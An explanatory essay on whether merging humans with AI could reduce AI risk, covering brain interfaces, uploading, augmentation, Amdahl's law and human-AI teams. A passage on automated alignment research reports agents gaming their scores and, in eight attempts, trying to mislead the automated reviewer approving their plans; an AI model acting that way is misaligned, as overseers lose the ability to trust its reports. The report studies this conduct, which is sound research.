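The leading AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. They answer to different governments and investors, and if one decided to merge its staff with its models, the others would not have to do the same.

Many more people can run a capable system than can train one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. A large company can still afford far more computers and run far more copies. But developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and those people can remove its safeguards. Nielsen cites a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that retraining an existing open model to give much more help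 with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. If the four-month lag persists, merging the staff of every leading company with AI would leave many other people able to run autonomous systems not much weaker than the best.

Musk's original plan for safety relied on publishing AI advances openly. Wait But Why, though sympathetic to the plan, called it a serious concern that people with bad intentions would also benefit from those advances.

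The best-known backers of merging are also building autonomous AI. In 2015 Musk told Urban that "we shouldn't build" superintelligent AI. Two years later he said his warnings had clearly had no effect, so he would have to help develop it in a good way. He later founded xAI, which makes the Grok models. Altman's OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would not be merged with humans, and it would be used partly to make better AI.

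Musk and Altman have both warned about AI that is separate from humans, and both found reasons to build it before merging was available. This does not have to be hypocrisy, since someone who expects others to build autonomous AI anyway might reasonably want to be among the first and support merging as insurance. But it is strong evidence that some builders will have reason to build autonomous AI.

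### What universal merging would require

If it is not enough for some people to merge, one reply is that everyone should. Altman's hope for a single team suggests this, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) interprets it as a proposal for all humans and all machines. Merging would then have changed everyone, including anyone who builds AI, so the first premise would not count against it.

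Merging humans with AI is still very far from practical. *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, a hostile article in the magazine Current Affairs, reported that 12 people had a Neuralink implant and 10,000 were on the waiting list. Even if the number of implants has since grown a hundredfold, only about 1,200 of the world's more than eight billion people would have one, and a medical implant falls far short of a merge.

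To stop others from building autonomous AI, merging would also have to include people who don't want it. Musk's offer of an AI extension to everyone who wanted one might still leave out the builders who matter most. Hyperdimensional's right to opt out is humane, but people who used it could still build autonomous AI. Preventing that would mean forcing people to connect their brains to a machine, or at least barring those who refused from working on AI.

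Forcing everyone to merge would not be enough either, because merged people could still build autonomous AI. A merged engineer could start an autonomous agent and leave it running unattended, just as an unmerged one could. Universal merging would remove the risk only if everyone also stopped running AI outside human minds, deleted the open-weight models they had already downloaded, and kept the human part of each merged system from shrinking to nothing.

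A narrower version would merge only the people able to train the most advanced models, perhaps several thousand. This is easier to imagine and would cover the most capable systems for a while. But open-weight models are only months behind, so the group that had to merge would soon include anyone who could rent enough computers.

A reader of niplav's essay proposed connecting human brains to one another instead, so that people could coordinate better and become superintelligent together without creating AGI. People who could read each other's thoughts might find it easier to trust a promise not to build AGI, but they would learn nothing about the intentions of anyone who stayed unconnected.

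In all of these schemes, the protection comes from a rule against unmerged AI, but merging could make that rule easier to accept. A company that gave up autonomous systems would lose less if merged employees could do most of the same work. A government might sign a treaty that let it keep merged scientists and soldiers, even if it would refuse one that left it with nothing. How much this helps depends on how well merged people perform compared with autonomous AI. Few people would have much reason to break the rule if the two were nearly equal, but the first to break it would gain a great deal if the AI were far ahead.

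## The case that augmented humans could align or govern AI

Augmentation might be worth having even if humans cannot keep up with AI. *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post, argued that humans had to become superintelligent before they lost control of AI. Shulman (2023), replying in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, doubted that any enhancement would keep people level with AGI for more than a few weeks or months. He reasoned that developers would keep improving the AI half of a merged system while the brain stayed much the same, so the whole would soon be basically an AI system. In Shulman's view, augmentation would have to help early, mainly by enabling people to make better decisions, such as ones that led to the first AGI being successfully aligned.

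This requires much less from augmentation than McConaghy's race does. A few months' lead, or better researchers at the right moment, might be enough if people used that advantage to determine how the first very capable systems behave. It also avoids the problem that merging changes only the people who merge, because any developer could copy a method for aligning AI.

Shulman was less enthusiastic about brain-computer interfaces than about augmentation in general. He thought the speed of human thinking was a tighter limit than connection speed. Much of the variation in people's mental ability also arises while the brain is developing, which makes an adult brain hard to improve. He also saw little point in using an implant to explain human wishes to an AI, because an AI that was trying to help would understand speech perfectly well, and nobody should give an untrustworthy one access to their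 brain.

### How a short advantage could be enough

Augmented people might use a temporary advantage to solve the alignment problem, persuade others not to build dangerous AI, or keep such AI under control for a while.

The hope that augmented humans could solve alignment rests on the belief that it is too hard for the people now working on it. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* claims that nobody alive can work out how to make AGI that leads to a humane future, because this probably involves philosophical problems that today's population could not solve in the few decades available. Its goal is to create many people whose mental abilities are seven standard deviations above average. A standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, is usually 15 points on an IQ scale. Only about one person in a trillion is seven standard deviations above average, so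 most likely nobody alive today is. About one in a billion is six above, which should amount to about eight people.

Some supporters of brain interfaces want to produce people three to six standard deviations beyond the most capable humans alive at the kinds of thinking that matter for catastrophic risk. If the most capable of eight billion people is about six standard deviations above average, these people would be nine to twelve above average. The supporters reason that success in research and politics is heavily concentrated among the most intelligent, so one such person could matter more than many ordinary experts. A mathematician or philosopher of that ability would have a better chance of expressing corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, in a form a computer could follow.

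These figures look more precise than they are. Nobody has observed a person nine standard deviations above average, and the assumption that extra ability would keep producing discoveries at the same rate is a guess. The narrower claim, that a few exceptional people would make more progress on alignment than the same number of good ones, is more plausible.

The same supporters think that someone only mildly superhuman at influencing others could probably negotiate a pause in AI development. A pause would not require solving alignment first, and it could restrain builders who have no interest in safety. But a company that wanted to carry on could send its own augmented lobbyist to argue against a pause, and governments would still have to check that their rivals had stopped.

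Sotala and Yampolskiy described a plan for the case where mind uploading comes before AGI. Somebody could upload a team of researchers and run them much faster than the rest of humanity. At a hundred times normal speed, the team would get through fifty years of thinking in six months. If nobody else could upload a team in that time, the researchers could put safety first, with no competitor close enough to make them hurry. Sotala and Yampolskiy also thought that uploads would have some of the advantages of being software, which would make it easier for them to control later AGIs, at least for a while.

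The uploads' experiments would not speed up with them, however. If they had to train a large AI system to test an idea, a month-long training run would feel to them like eight years. They could do a great deal of philosophy and mathematics, but their speed would help much less with questions that only experiments could settle.

Uploading might also come too late. It may require copying a brain in fine detail, which takes enormous computing power, while an AGI could use principles that need less. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Yudkowsky's analogy that it is easier to learn aerodynamics and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. On the other side, they note that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Shulman worried that researchers who understood pieces of the brain could use that knowledge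 to build AGI before anyone uploaded a particular person. He thought uploading was relatively promising if attempted with help from early AGI, but people would then need an early AGI they could trust.

### Halting AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would halt AI development first, then make humans smarter, and build superintelligence only once the smarter humans knew how to do it safely. They give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Advocates of merging, by contrast, tend to say that nobody can stop AI, so people had better join it. Yudkowsky had earlier told Horgan that he could not see any law delaying AI for very long, so he is now calling for a halt that he once thought unlikely to work.

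Yudkowsky and Soares's hopes for augmentation depend more on judgement than on inventiveness. They do not think alignment is unsolvable, but they think today's humans could easily believe they had solved it when they hadn't. They compare the situation to alchemy, whose practitioners regularly fooled themselves. Scientists can usually discover such mistakes without killing everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Einstein shows that a human can sometimes find the right answer from very little evidence, since he worked out general relativity by thinking hard, long before clocks on satellites confirmed it.

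Even these people would need years or decades. *If Anyone Builds It* says the plan cannot run alongside AI development, because people well past Einstein's level probably still could not design a safe superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. A reader who commented on *We have to Upgrade* had reached a similar view. He had started a doctorate in neuroscience to enhance human intelligence, then left as AGI began to look closer. He now thought that the same effort would delay AI more than it would speed up augmentation.

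Yudkowsky and Soares reverse the usual case for merging by putting a halt first. They rely on stopping AI to keep people alive, and see augmentation as a way to end the halt safely. *New cause area* also treats a pause as the top priority, but argues that "in the long run, you still need an out". Its rough guess is that having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by about a percentage point.

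A halt to building more dangerous AI systems would by itself answer the objection to merging, whether or not anyone had augmented their brain. It would also hinder merging, because people would have no stronger AI to connect to. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore put their hopes in biotechnology, and want modestly smarter humans with much the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

Critics have called this the AI companies' plan with humans in place of machines, because both plans leave alignment to somebody or something smarter. The usual answer is that a human with ordinary motives needs to become more intelligent, which is a problem for biology, while an intelligent AI needs to acquire good motives, which nobody knows how to guarantee. This answer works best for small increases in intelligence, because a person with an IQ of 300 and ordinary ambitions might be frightening too. Yudkowsky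 and Soares would raise intelligence only slowly, in visibly altruistic people working in a well-designed institution, and they accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

### Whether safety research would gain more

Without a halt to AI development, augmentation would also speed up the people who build AI. For this reason, niplav thought brain interfaces might do no good unless they also made people wiser. Sotala and Yampolskiy raised the same difficulty about enhancement in general, which might turn mysteries into solvable problems but would also make dangerous technologies easier to develop.

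The effect of augmentation on AI risk depends heavily on who becomes faster. Suppose that at today's pace researchers need 15 years to solve alignment, while developers need 10 years to build an AI that could cause a catastrophe.

| Who becomes faster | Alignment solved after | Dangerous AI built after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years too late |
| Everyone, twice as fast | 7.5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years too late |
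| Only safety researchers, twice as fast | 7.5 years | 10 years | 2.5 years to spare |
| Everyone, twice as fast, but half of AI progress comes from hardware | 7.5 years | 6.7 years | 10 months too late |
| Everyone, four times as fast, but half of AI progress comes from hardware | 3.75 years | 4 years | 3 months to spare |

If augmentation speeds up AI research and alignment research equally, both dates come sooner but in the same order. In the last two rows, half of AI progress comes from adding computers, which augmented researchers are assumed not to speed up. Augmenting everyone then speeds up alignment more than AI, but people have to become more than three times as fast before alignment comes first. If alignment needed 20 years or more at today's pace, no equal speed-up for everyone would be enough. The numbers are invented, and the assumption that safety research never has to wait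 for hardware makes augmentation look more helpful than it would be.

The blogger tsvibt (2025), who defends human intelligence amplification (HIA), argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that it would on balance reduce the danger from AGI, even though it could produce more smart people to work on AGI. A companion post, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists every reason tsvibt could think of why amplification might instead increase the danger, and asks readers which they find most worrying.

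Yudkowsky and Soares's remarks on judgement suggest a good reason why augmentation might help safety research more than capabilities research. A developer who wants a more capable AI can try something, measure the result and try again, which works tolerably well even for people who are often wrong. Safety researchers cannot always do this, because a failed test of a superintelligence might leave no one able to run another. If augmentation made people better at knowing when they were mistaken, it would help most where there are few chances to learn from mistakes. But this depends on the kind of augmentation, since a larger memory or a faster link to a search engine would help an engineer at least as much as a safety researcher.

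More intelligent AI developers might also change their minds about their work. niplav considered the possibility that wisdom is not separate from intelligence, and that people worry about AI largely because they happen to encounter the arguments and find them convincing. In that case, more intelligent people could take in more information and engage with those arguments sooner, and some would probably change sides. But Musk and Altman went on to build AI despite their own warnings.

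The remaining hope is that safety researchers get brain interfaces first. niplav suggested that the devices could be pivotal if a company concerned about alignment, such as Neuralink, gained a strong lead and supplied them only to organisations working on alignment. That looks optimistic now, since the backers of Neuralink and Merge Labs have their own AI engineers who could use the devices.

### Getting every builder to use the method

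If augmented researchers did solve alignment in time, their method would protect people only from the systems whose builders used it. Defenders can reply that most builders would want to use it. Hardly anyone wants an AI that turns on its owner, so a cheap method that left the system just as capable could spread without any law. Alignment research has a great advantage over merging here, because a developer who would never agree to brain surgery might happily adopt a new training method.

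An expensive or slow alignment method would spread less easily. If it doubled the price of training or added a year of testing, a company in a close race might skip it and decide that its own precautions were good enough. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about human judgement, some builders would also reject a method that worked and use a flawed one of their own, because they could not tell the difference.

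Other builders would strip the alignment method out of an open-weight model or, like Aum Shinrikyo, would want an aligned system to do terrible things. Stopping such people would take more than a solution to alignment. It might take a law requiring alignment, or aligned systems powerful enough to stop the dangerous ones.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

If alignment mainly needs more research, AI can already supply some of it without any change to human brains. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that correct faults in smaller AI models. The ten faults included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent surveyed earlier research, proposed a training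 method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The experimenters barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model and rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research took up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

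Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction, which is a fairer sign of their ability. They also cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

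Another experiment tested whether an AI could help align a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had a head start because the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Still, the best result used only about 2,400 examples, which suggests that some alignment methods could be cheap enough for almost any developer to adopt.

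These results make augmentation less attractive as a way to get more alignment research. People can already rent automated researchers by the hour and run more of them by adding computers. An augmented researcher would have to contribute something that automated researchers could not.

Augmented humans are most likely to contribute judgement on questions that no test can settle. Chen and colleagues chose to study faults that public tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a longer programme in which each generation of AI helps to align the next, and argues that it could fail even if no AI sabotaged the work. Much alignment research is hard to supervise, so it could contain systematic errors that neither the humans nor the agents noticed. People would then release a misaligned system, confident that it was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that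 such work is hard to check, and add that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous.

Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. None of the study's reported methods came from a cheating attempt. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself.

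Automated research, like augmentation, may favour capability over safety. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to test. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each trial would take much longer. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. People who could judge an alignment proposal well without much feedback would then be more valuable, but there would also be less time to produce them.

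## Does a human part make an AI system stronger or slower?

If merged people and unmerged systems can use the same AI, the human brain is the only difference between them. Whether the brain is an advantage depends on what it contributes and how long the AI has to wait for it.

### Waiting for the human part

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up only part of a computation brings a limited gain, because the part left at its old speed soon takes up nearly all the time. This limit, now called Amdahl's law, also applies to a person and an AI working together. Suppose a project would take a person 100 hours. The person keeps 10 hours of thinking and hands the other 90 to an AI that works 100 times faster. The AI needs 54 minutes, so the project takes 10.9 hours. That is about 9 times faster than before, but the AI is idle for 10 of those hours.

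Merging might help by making the person think faster. If their speed doubled, the project would finish in 5.9 hours, about 17 times faster than at the start. An unmerged system that also did the person's share, at the same hundredfold speed, would finish in one hour.

More generally, let *h* be the fraction of the original time that goes on human thinking, *m* how many times faster merging makes the human, and *a* how many times faster the AI is. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h*/*m* + (1 − *h*)/*a*). With *h* at 10 percent, the results are:

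| Speed of the AI | Human part at normal speed | Human part twice as fast | No human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times faster | 7.1 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 100 times | 9.2 times faster | 17 times faster | 100 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times faster | 20 times faster | 1,000 times faster |

The merged person in this example receives every improvement in AI as soon as the unmerged system does, but still falls further behind. The unmerged system is 1.4 times as fast as the merged person in the first row and about 51 times as fast in the last. McConaghy hopes that people could keep pace by attaching a larger silicon part, but this would not reduce the hours that the brain needs.

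niplav similarly argued that brain interfaces offer an advantage "by a constant factor", which AI soon cancels out as it improves. If AI's capability keeps doubling, a tenfold advantage is gone after a little over three doublings and a thousandfold advantage after ten, so even a much bigger advantage doesn't last much longer. niplav allowed that a large enough increase in the quantity of interaction could change its quality, and came to value research on brain interfaces about one and a half times as highly as before. But the constant factor was still the main reason for not taking the interfaces seriously as a way to align AI.

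A merged person could close most of the speed gap with an unmerged AI by leaving more of the thinking to their AI. If a task takes an unaided person 100 hours, an AI 100 times faster finishes it in 1 hour. A merged person whose own speed had doubled could finish within 2 hours if they kept only about 2 of the original 100 hours of work for themselves. Competition would push merged people to hand over more of the work.

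### When the human part is worth the wait

These calculations cover only time, and they assume the AI could do the person's ten hours of thinking equally well. If it can't, the system may finish sooner without the person but fail at the task.

Suppose the unmerged system still takes an hour per attempt but succeeds only one time in ten, and that anybody can recognise a success. It would need ten hours on average, so the merged person, who reliably succeeds in 5.9 hours, would be faster. The two would be equally fast if the unmerged system succeeded about one time in six. However, its owner could run 30 attempts at once, and about 96 percent of the time at least one would succeed within the hour.

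The human part is therefore worth most where nobody can easily recognise success. More attempts then produce more candidates without showing which one is right, so a person with good judgement could be worth almost any delay. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is like this, and some decisions about politics or long-term strategy may be too. The human part is worth least for tasks like writing a program that has to pass a reliable set of tests.

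Amdahl's law also assumes that the AI stops and waits for the person. In practice, the AI could work on one part of a project while the person considered another, which would avoid some of the delay. A merged mind might do this without effort. But eventually the AI would need the person's decision to continue. It could wait, in which case the brain would limit the system's speed, or it could decide for itself. An AI that usually decided for itself would work much like an unmerged system, and the person would find out later what it had done.

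### Whether communication or thinking is the limit

Some of the ten hours in the example would go to reading the AI's output and typing replies. A brain interface could plausibly reduce that time. Musk's hope of an improvement by many orders of magnitude depends on most of the delay coming from reading and typing.

The best-known evidence against him is *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), in which two Caltech neuroscientists estimated that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses, but that their behavior carries only about 10. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Meister explained the calculation to The Transmitter using the example of someone typing up a handwritten page. In the next second, the typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 strings of letters. Picking one takes about ten yes-or-no choices,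 since ten 2s multiplied together make 1,024, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keys doesn't raise the rate, because the text comes out the same.

If thinking sets this limit, a faster connection will not raise it. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* concluded that people would still communicate at 10 bits a second through the interfaces that technology entrepreneurs have proposed. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought.

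The speech implant of the man with ALS fits this view so far. He averages 56 words a minute, compared with about 120 for a fast typist, which by the same measure is something like 5 bits a second. The implant has not let him communicate faster than an ordinary person can type, although its makers were not trying to achieve that.

In the example of the 100-hour project, suppose the person spent 4 of their 10 hours reading and typing and 6 thinking. A perfect interface that eliminated the 4 hours would cut the project from 10.9 hours to 6.9, making it about 14 times faster than the original 100. The unmerged system would need only one hour. Shulman's view that thinking is a tighter limit than connection speed implies that even 4 hours may overestimate the time an interface could save.

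The figure of 10 bits a second is disputed. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, considered the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts the bottleneck at less than 50 bits a second across a range of tasks. That is up to five times higher, but still far short of the hoped-for gain of many orders of magnitude. The essay is on the website of Paradromics, a brain implant company that would have a commercial reason to prefer a larger number.

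A more serious difficulty is that the estimate measures behaviour. Every subject had to use hands, a voice or some other part of the body, and nobody has measured how quickly ideas could pass between a brain and an AI that shared its thoughts. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts that plans or meanings may flow faster inside the brain and calls how much faster an empirical question, but doubts that the difference is orders of magnitude. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold while the timing of their main rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because muscles work at much the same speed in all mammals. A brain that has always had to control a body may have no reason to form intentions much faster than the body can carry them out.

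Sauerbrei's point suggests another way around the limit: an interface could read signals that never become conscious choices, such as slight unease about a plan, and pass them directly to the AI. Jiang expects better implants to pick up many such signals, including words a person is only considering and actions they are about to cancel. But these are not yet the person's decisions. Someone reading silently, for example, has words active in their brain that they do not mean to say. If the AI acts on such signals without asking, it is guessing what the person wants, and if it asks, it has to wait for an answer. Jiang argues that as implants improve, the speed at which people can confirm what they mean will increasingly determine how fast the combined system can work.

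A low information rate doesn't by itself make human control weak. Jiang gives the example of solving a Rubik's cube, where the person makes only a few real decisions a second and the fingers, reflexes and mechanism of the cube handle the rest. In the same way, a person could steer a very powerful AI with few words if it understood them well, since ten bits are enough to pick one plan out of about 1,000.

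The human part slows the system down because people need more time to choose well than to just pick something. If the AI part runs a thousand times faster, as Buterin imagines, a five-minute human decision would last three and a half days in the AI part's own time. A patient AI could accept that delay, but an unmerged competitor wouldn't have to.

### The shrinking biological share

The brain also stays roughly the same size while the technology attached to it grows. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) discussed Hawking's suggestion that people connect their brains to computers so that AI would help human intelligence instead of opposing it. He imagined tiny robots among the neurons that would communicate with them wirelessly and create trillions of new connections. But he noted that electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the brain's, and he credited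 Moravec with observing that a hybrid brain would ultimately be "99.999…% nonbiological".

De Garis describes a more extreme difference in *The Artilect War*, which estimates that a brain has 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections that carry up to 10 bits a second. That gives 10^16 bits a second, not far from McConaghy's 20 petaflops. A hand-held machine that stored one bit on each atom could in theory process 10^40 bits a second. If someone attached one to their brain, the brain would do about one part in a trillion trillion of the processing. De Garis expected the people most afraid of such machines to see little difference between the machine alone and a person who had added one to their brain.

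De Garis thought engineers might store a bit on a single atom by about 2020. They have not managed this in any ordinary computer, so his numbers are a poor guide to this century. Raw processing is also a poor measure of intelligence. De Garis himself remarked that the best supercomputers of his day nearly matched the brain's processing rate but were nowhere near as intelligent. The weaker claim, that the biological share of a hybrid would shrink as its silicon part grew, would hold even without his numbers if the brain stayed much the same while chips improved.

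The brain could still be important even if it did only a tiny share of the processing. The captain of a container ship decides where it goes while supplying almost none of the power that moves it. If merged people keep control of their AI part, as the argument has assumed, someone whose brain did a millionth of the thinking might still choose all the goals. But the brain's shrinking share undermines the claim that having one would make the merged system more capable than its rivals. The system would be about as capable as an AI with the same hardware, but slowed by any time it spent consulting the brain.

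Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, tries to show mathematically that control has a limit too. Kitamura assumes that a person's own brain must do any thinking that determines whether their consent is valid. A machine can prepare the decision, but it can't exchange more information with the brain than the brain can process. The amount of valid consent a person can give is therefore fixed, however powerful the machine becomes. AI grows exponentially in the model, so it eventually surpasses any person who relies on an implant alone. Kitamura proposes adding living brain tissue grown from stem cells, which would raise the limit but might also change who the person is.

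The result follows almost directly from the assumption, and the model contains no measurements. The model also treats a limit on consent as a limit on ability. A person can consent once to a broad plan and let the machine make ten thousand smaller decisions under it, as a company's owner does with employees. The ceiling matters most for someone who wants to approve each important step, because an implant alone would not give them both close control and full speed.

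Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, argued that a human mind would remain at a disadvantage even if its biology were replaced altogether. He imagined uploaded humans living alongside AI programs in a world made of computers, where everyone had to earn the memory and processing time they used. He compared the human in this world to a deep-sea diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. The uploads would no longer have slow neurons, but their minds would still be designed for a body. They would need a simulated body to stay sane, and would have to see data as books or treasure chests and other programs as animals or demons. All of this would take processing time that the AIs could use for work.

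Moravec thought that a few humans might make a living from human-flavoured art. The others would be tempted to economise, first by dropping the simulated body and then by replacing parts of their own thinking with programs bought from the AIs, until nothing recognisably human remained. This was a story about a distant future, and his only evidence was the chess programs of the time, which worked without any concept of a board or an opponent. Today's language models are trained on human writing and use human concepts easily, so they would have less difficulty dealing with a human mind than he supposed. But his argument separates two problems that people often confuse. A human mind could be a handicap because it is slow or because it evolved for other work, and faster hardware would fix only the slowness.

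Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that much depended on how people extended their brains. If an artificial extension used the same basic architecture as the brain and gradually integrated with it, the person would have more of the same kind of mind and might keep their values. The human way of thinking would also no longer depend on a few pounds of tissue. This is probably the best answer to the claim that the human part must dwindle to nothing. But engineers would have to understand the brain well enough to build more of it, and the extended mind would still have to compete with AI designed only for performance.

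### Cyborg periods

A human part may help for a time and then become a hindrance. *Cyborg Periods*, a forum post based mostly on AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit's ideas, divides the history of any kind of work into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, so a team of both beats either alone. In the AI period, AI is so far ahead that the human contribution is negligible or harmful.

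Different kinds of work go through the three periods at different times. When the post appeared, it placed alignment research and high-level decisions in organisations in the human period; visual art, programming and trading in the cyborg period; and chess, go and shogi in the AI period. Some kinds of work might never reach the AI period, and others might skip the cyborg period. The post argues that even short cyborg periods could be decisive, because people would have more power than ever before and a better idea of what very advanced AI would be like. It expects the most important decisions about releasing such systems to come during these periods.

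Defenders of merging can therefore concede that AI alone will eventually outperform merged people, and still reasonably argue that merged people would be the strongest actors during the cyborg period, when strength matters most. Merging might also lengthen that period by making the human part easier to consult. The argument depends on merging becoming available before the period ends.

A human can make a team worse even though they could always do whatever the AI suggests, as an example from the discussion under the post shows. Suppose the AI's judgement is better than the person's in 999 cases out of 1,000. The person should step in only in the remaining case, but they have to recognise it. If they can tell the two kinds of case apart with 99 percent accuracy, then in 1,000 decisions they will almost certainly catch the one the AI got wrong, but will also overrule it about ten times when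 it was right. They do more harm than good unless the rare case matters at least ten times as much as the others. It might matter that much if it is the one that causes a catastrophe, but nobody would keep the person for their effect on ordinary performance.

The same discussion offers a practical test of which period a field is in, based on how somebody would divide a $1,000 project budget between human labour and AI. In the human period they would spend all of it on people. In the cyborg period they would spend some on each, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period they would spend everything on AI, because another dollar's worth of human help would make the result worse. On this test, even a competent person can be useless to a team if the same money would achieve more when spent on computing.

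### Chess teams and other experiments

Rutt and Alexander drew opposite lessons from chess, one from the years when human-computer teams beat programs and the other from the years that followed, and the history supports both. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player used a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines. Kasparov later recounted that strong players with ordinary laptops outplayed a powerful chess machine, and that the winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because they were better at using the machines.

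Chess programs have since improved enormously, and it is hard to establish whether people still add anything. One reader of *Cyborg Periods* had found claims that mixed teams were still better than programs alone. Another replied that part of the evidence was a 2016 interview, and that ratings for programs and mixed teams are hard to compare because programs usually earn theirs in tournaments on equal hardware. Humans are most likely to help in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move. But most of those games now end in draws, which suggests that both sides play almost perfectly. Kulveit argued that a team could probably replace its human's contribution by buying more hardware.

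The time limit is the feature of correspondence chess most relevant to merging. Players can take days over a move, so consulting a human does no harm even if the human adds almost nothing. In a game with a few seconds per move, a team that stopped to consult the same person would lose on time. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it unusually easy for machines to practise. The period in which human-machine teams beat machines alone may therefore have been shorter in chess than it will be in politics or science.

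Human-AI teams have done less well in experiments on other tasks than in the chess stories. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The teams did better than people alone, but on average they did a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something, but there were far fewer of those.

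The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better working alone. In one experiment, people identified birds from photographs with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. In another, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. People who were better than the AI at a task also seemed to be better at knowing when to trust it, while those who were worse tended to overrule it at the wrong moments.

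That pattern is evidence against the idea that adding a brain to a superior AI would make it even stronger. But the experiments mostly predate the current generation of AI and used people with little practice with the system they were using, whereas a merged person might have years of it. Merging could also change how well people judge their AI. People who could feel how confident the AI was might defer to it more sensibly. But if its suggestions felt like their own ideas, as Urban imagined, they might find it harder to notice which ones to doubt.

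Human ideas gave Chen and colleagues' automated alignment researchers no advantage either. But each idea was a single suggestion made at the start, and the agents could measure their own success on these problems, so one would expect people to add the least in cases like this.

### Human involvement in AI research in 2026

At AI companies, people still seem to contribute something that the systems lack. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully had needed a human to intervene. By the definition in *Cyborg Periods*, much of AI research is therefore still in the cyborg period.

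The figure means that the agent needed no help in nearly half of the successful tasks. But it covers only successes, so it does not show how often people stepped in and the task failed anyway. It also does not show whether an intervention was a two-minute correction or an afternoon's work. This matters because, by Amdahl's law, the time saved by removing people depends on how much of the total time their part takes. If a person spent ten minutes on a task that took an agent five hours, removing the person would save almost no time, but it would save most of a day if the agent had waited overnight for those ten minutes.

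Anthropic's figures suggest that the human share of its AI research and development is falling quickly. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervise what Claude leads. The exact percentage should be treated with some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and, as a company that sells AI, benefits from a high number. The size of the increase is harder to dismiss, provided Anthropic measured both figures in the same way.

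These people all work through screens and keyboards, so the evidence about merging is indirect. An engineer who steps in to help an agent has to find out what it has been doing, work out what went wrong and explain what to do instead. An implant might greatly speed up finding out what the agent did and explaining what to do, but it would help less with working out what went wrong unless it also made the engineer a better thinker. Nobody seems to have published how engineers' time divides among these tasks, although the companies could probably find out from their own records. If engineers spend most of their time catching up on what the agent did, merging could greatly reduce the delay a human part adds.

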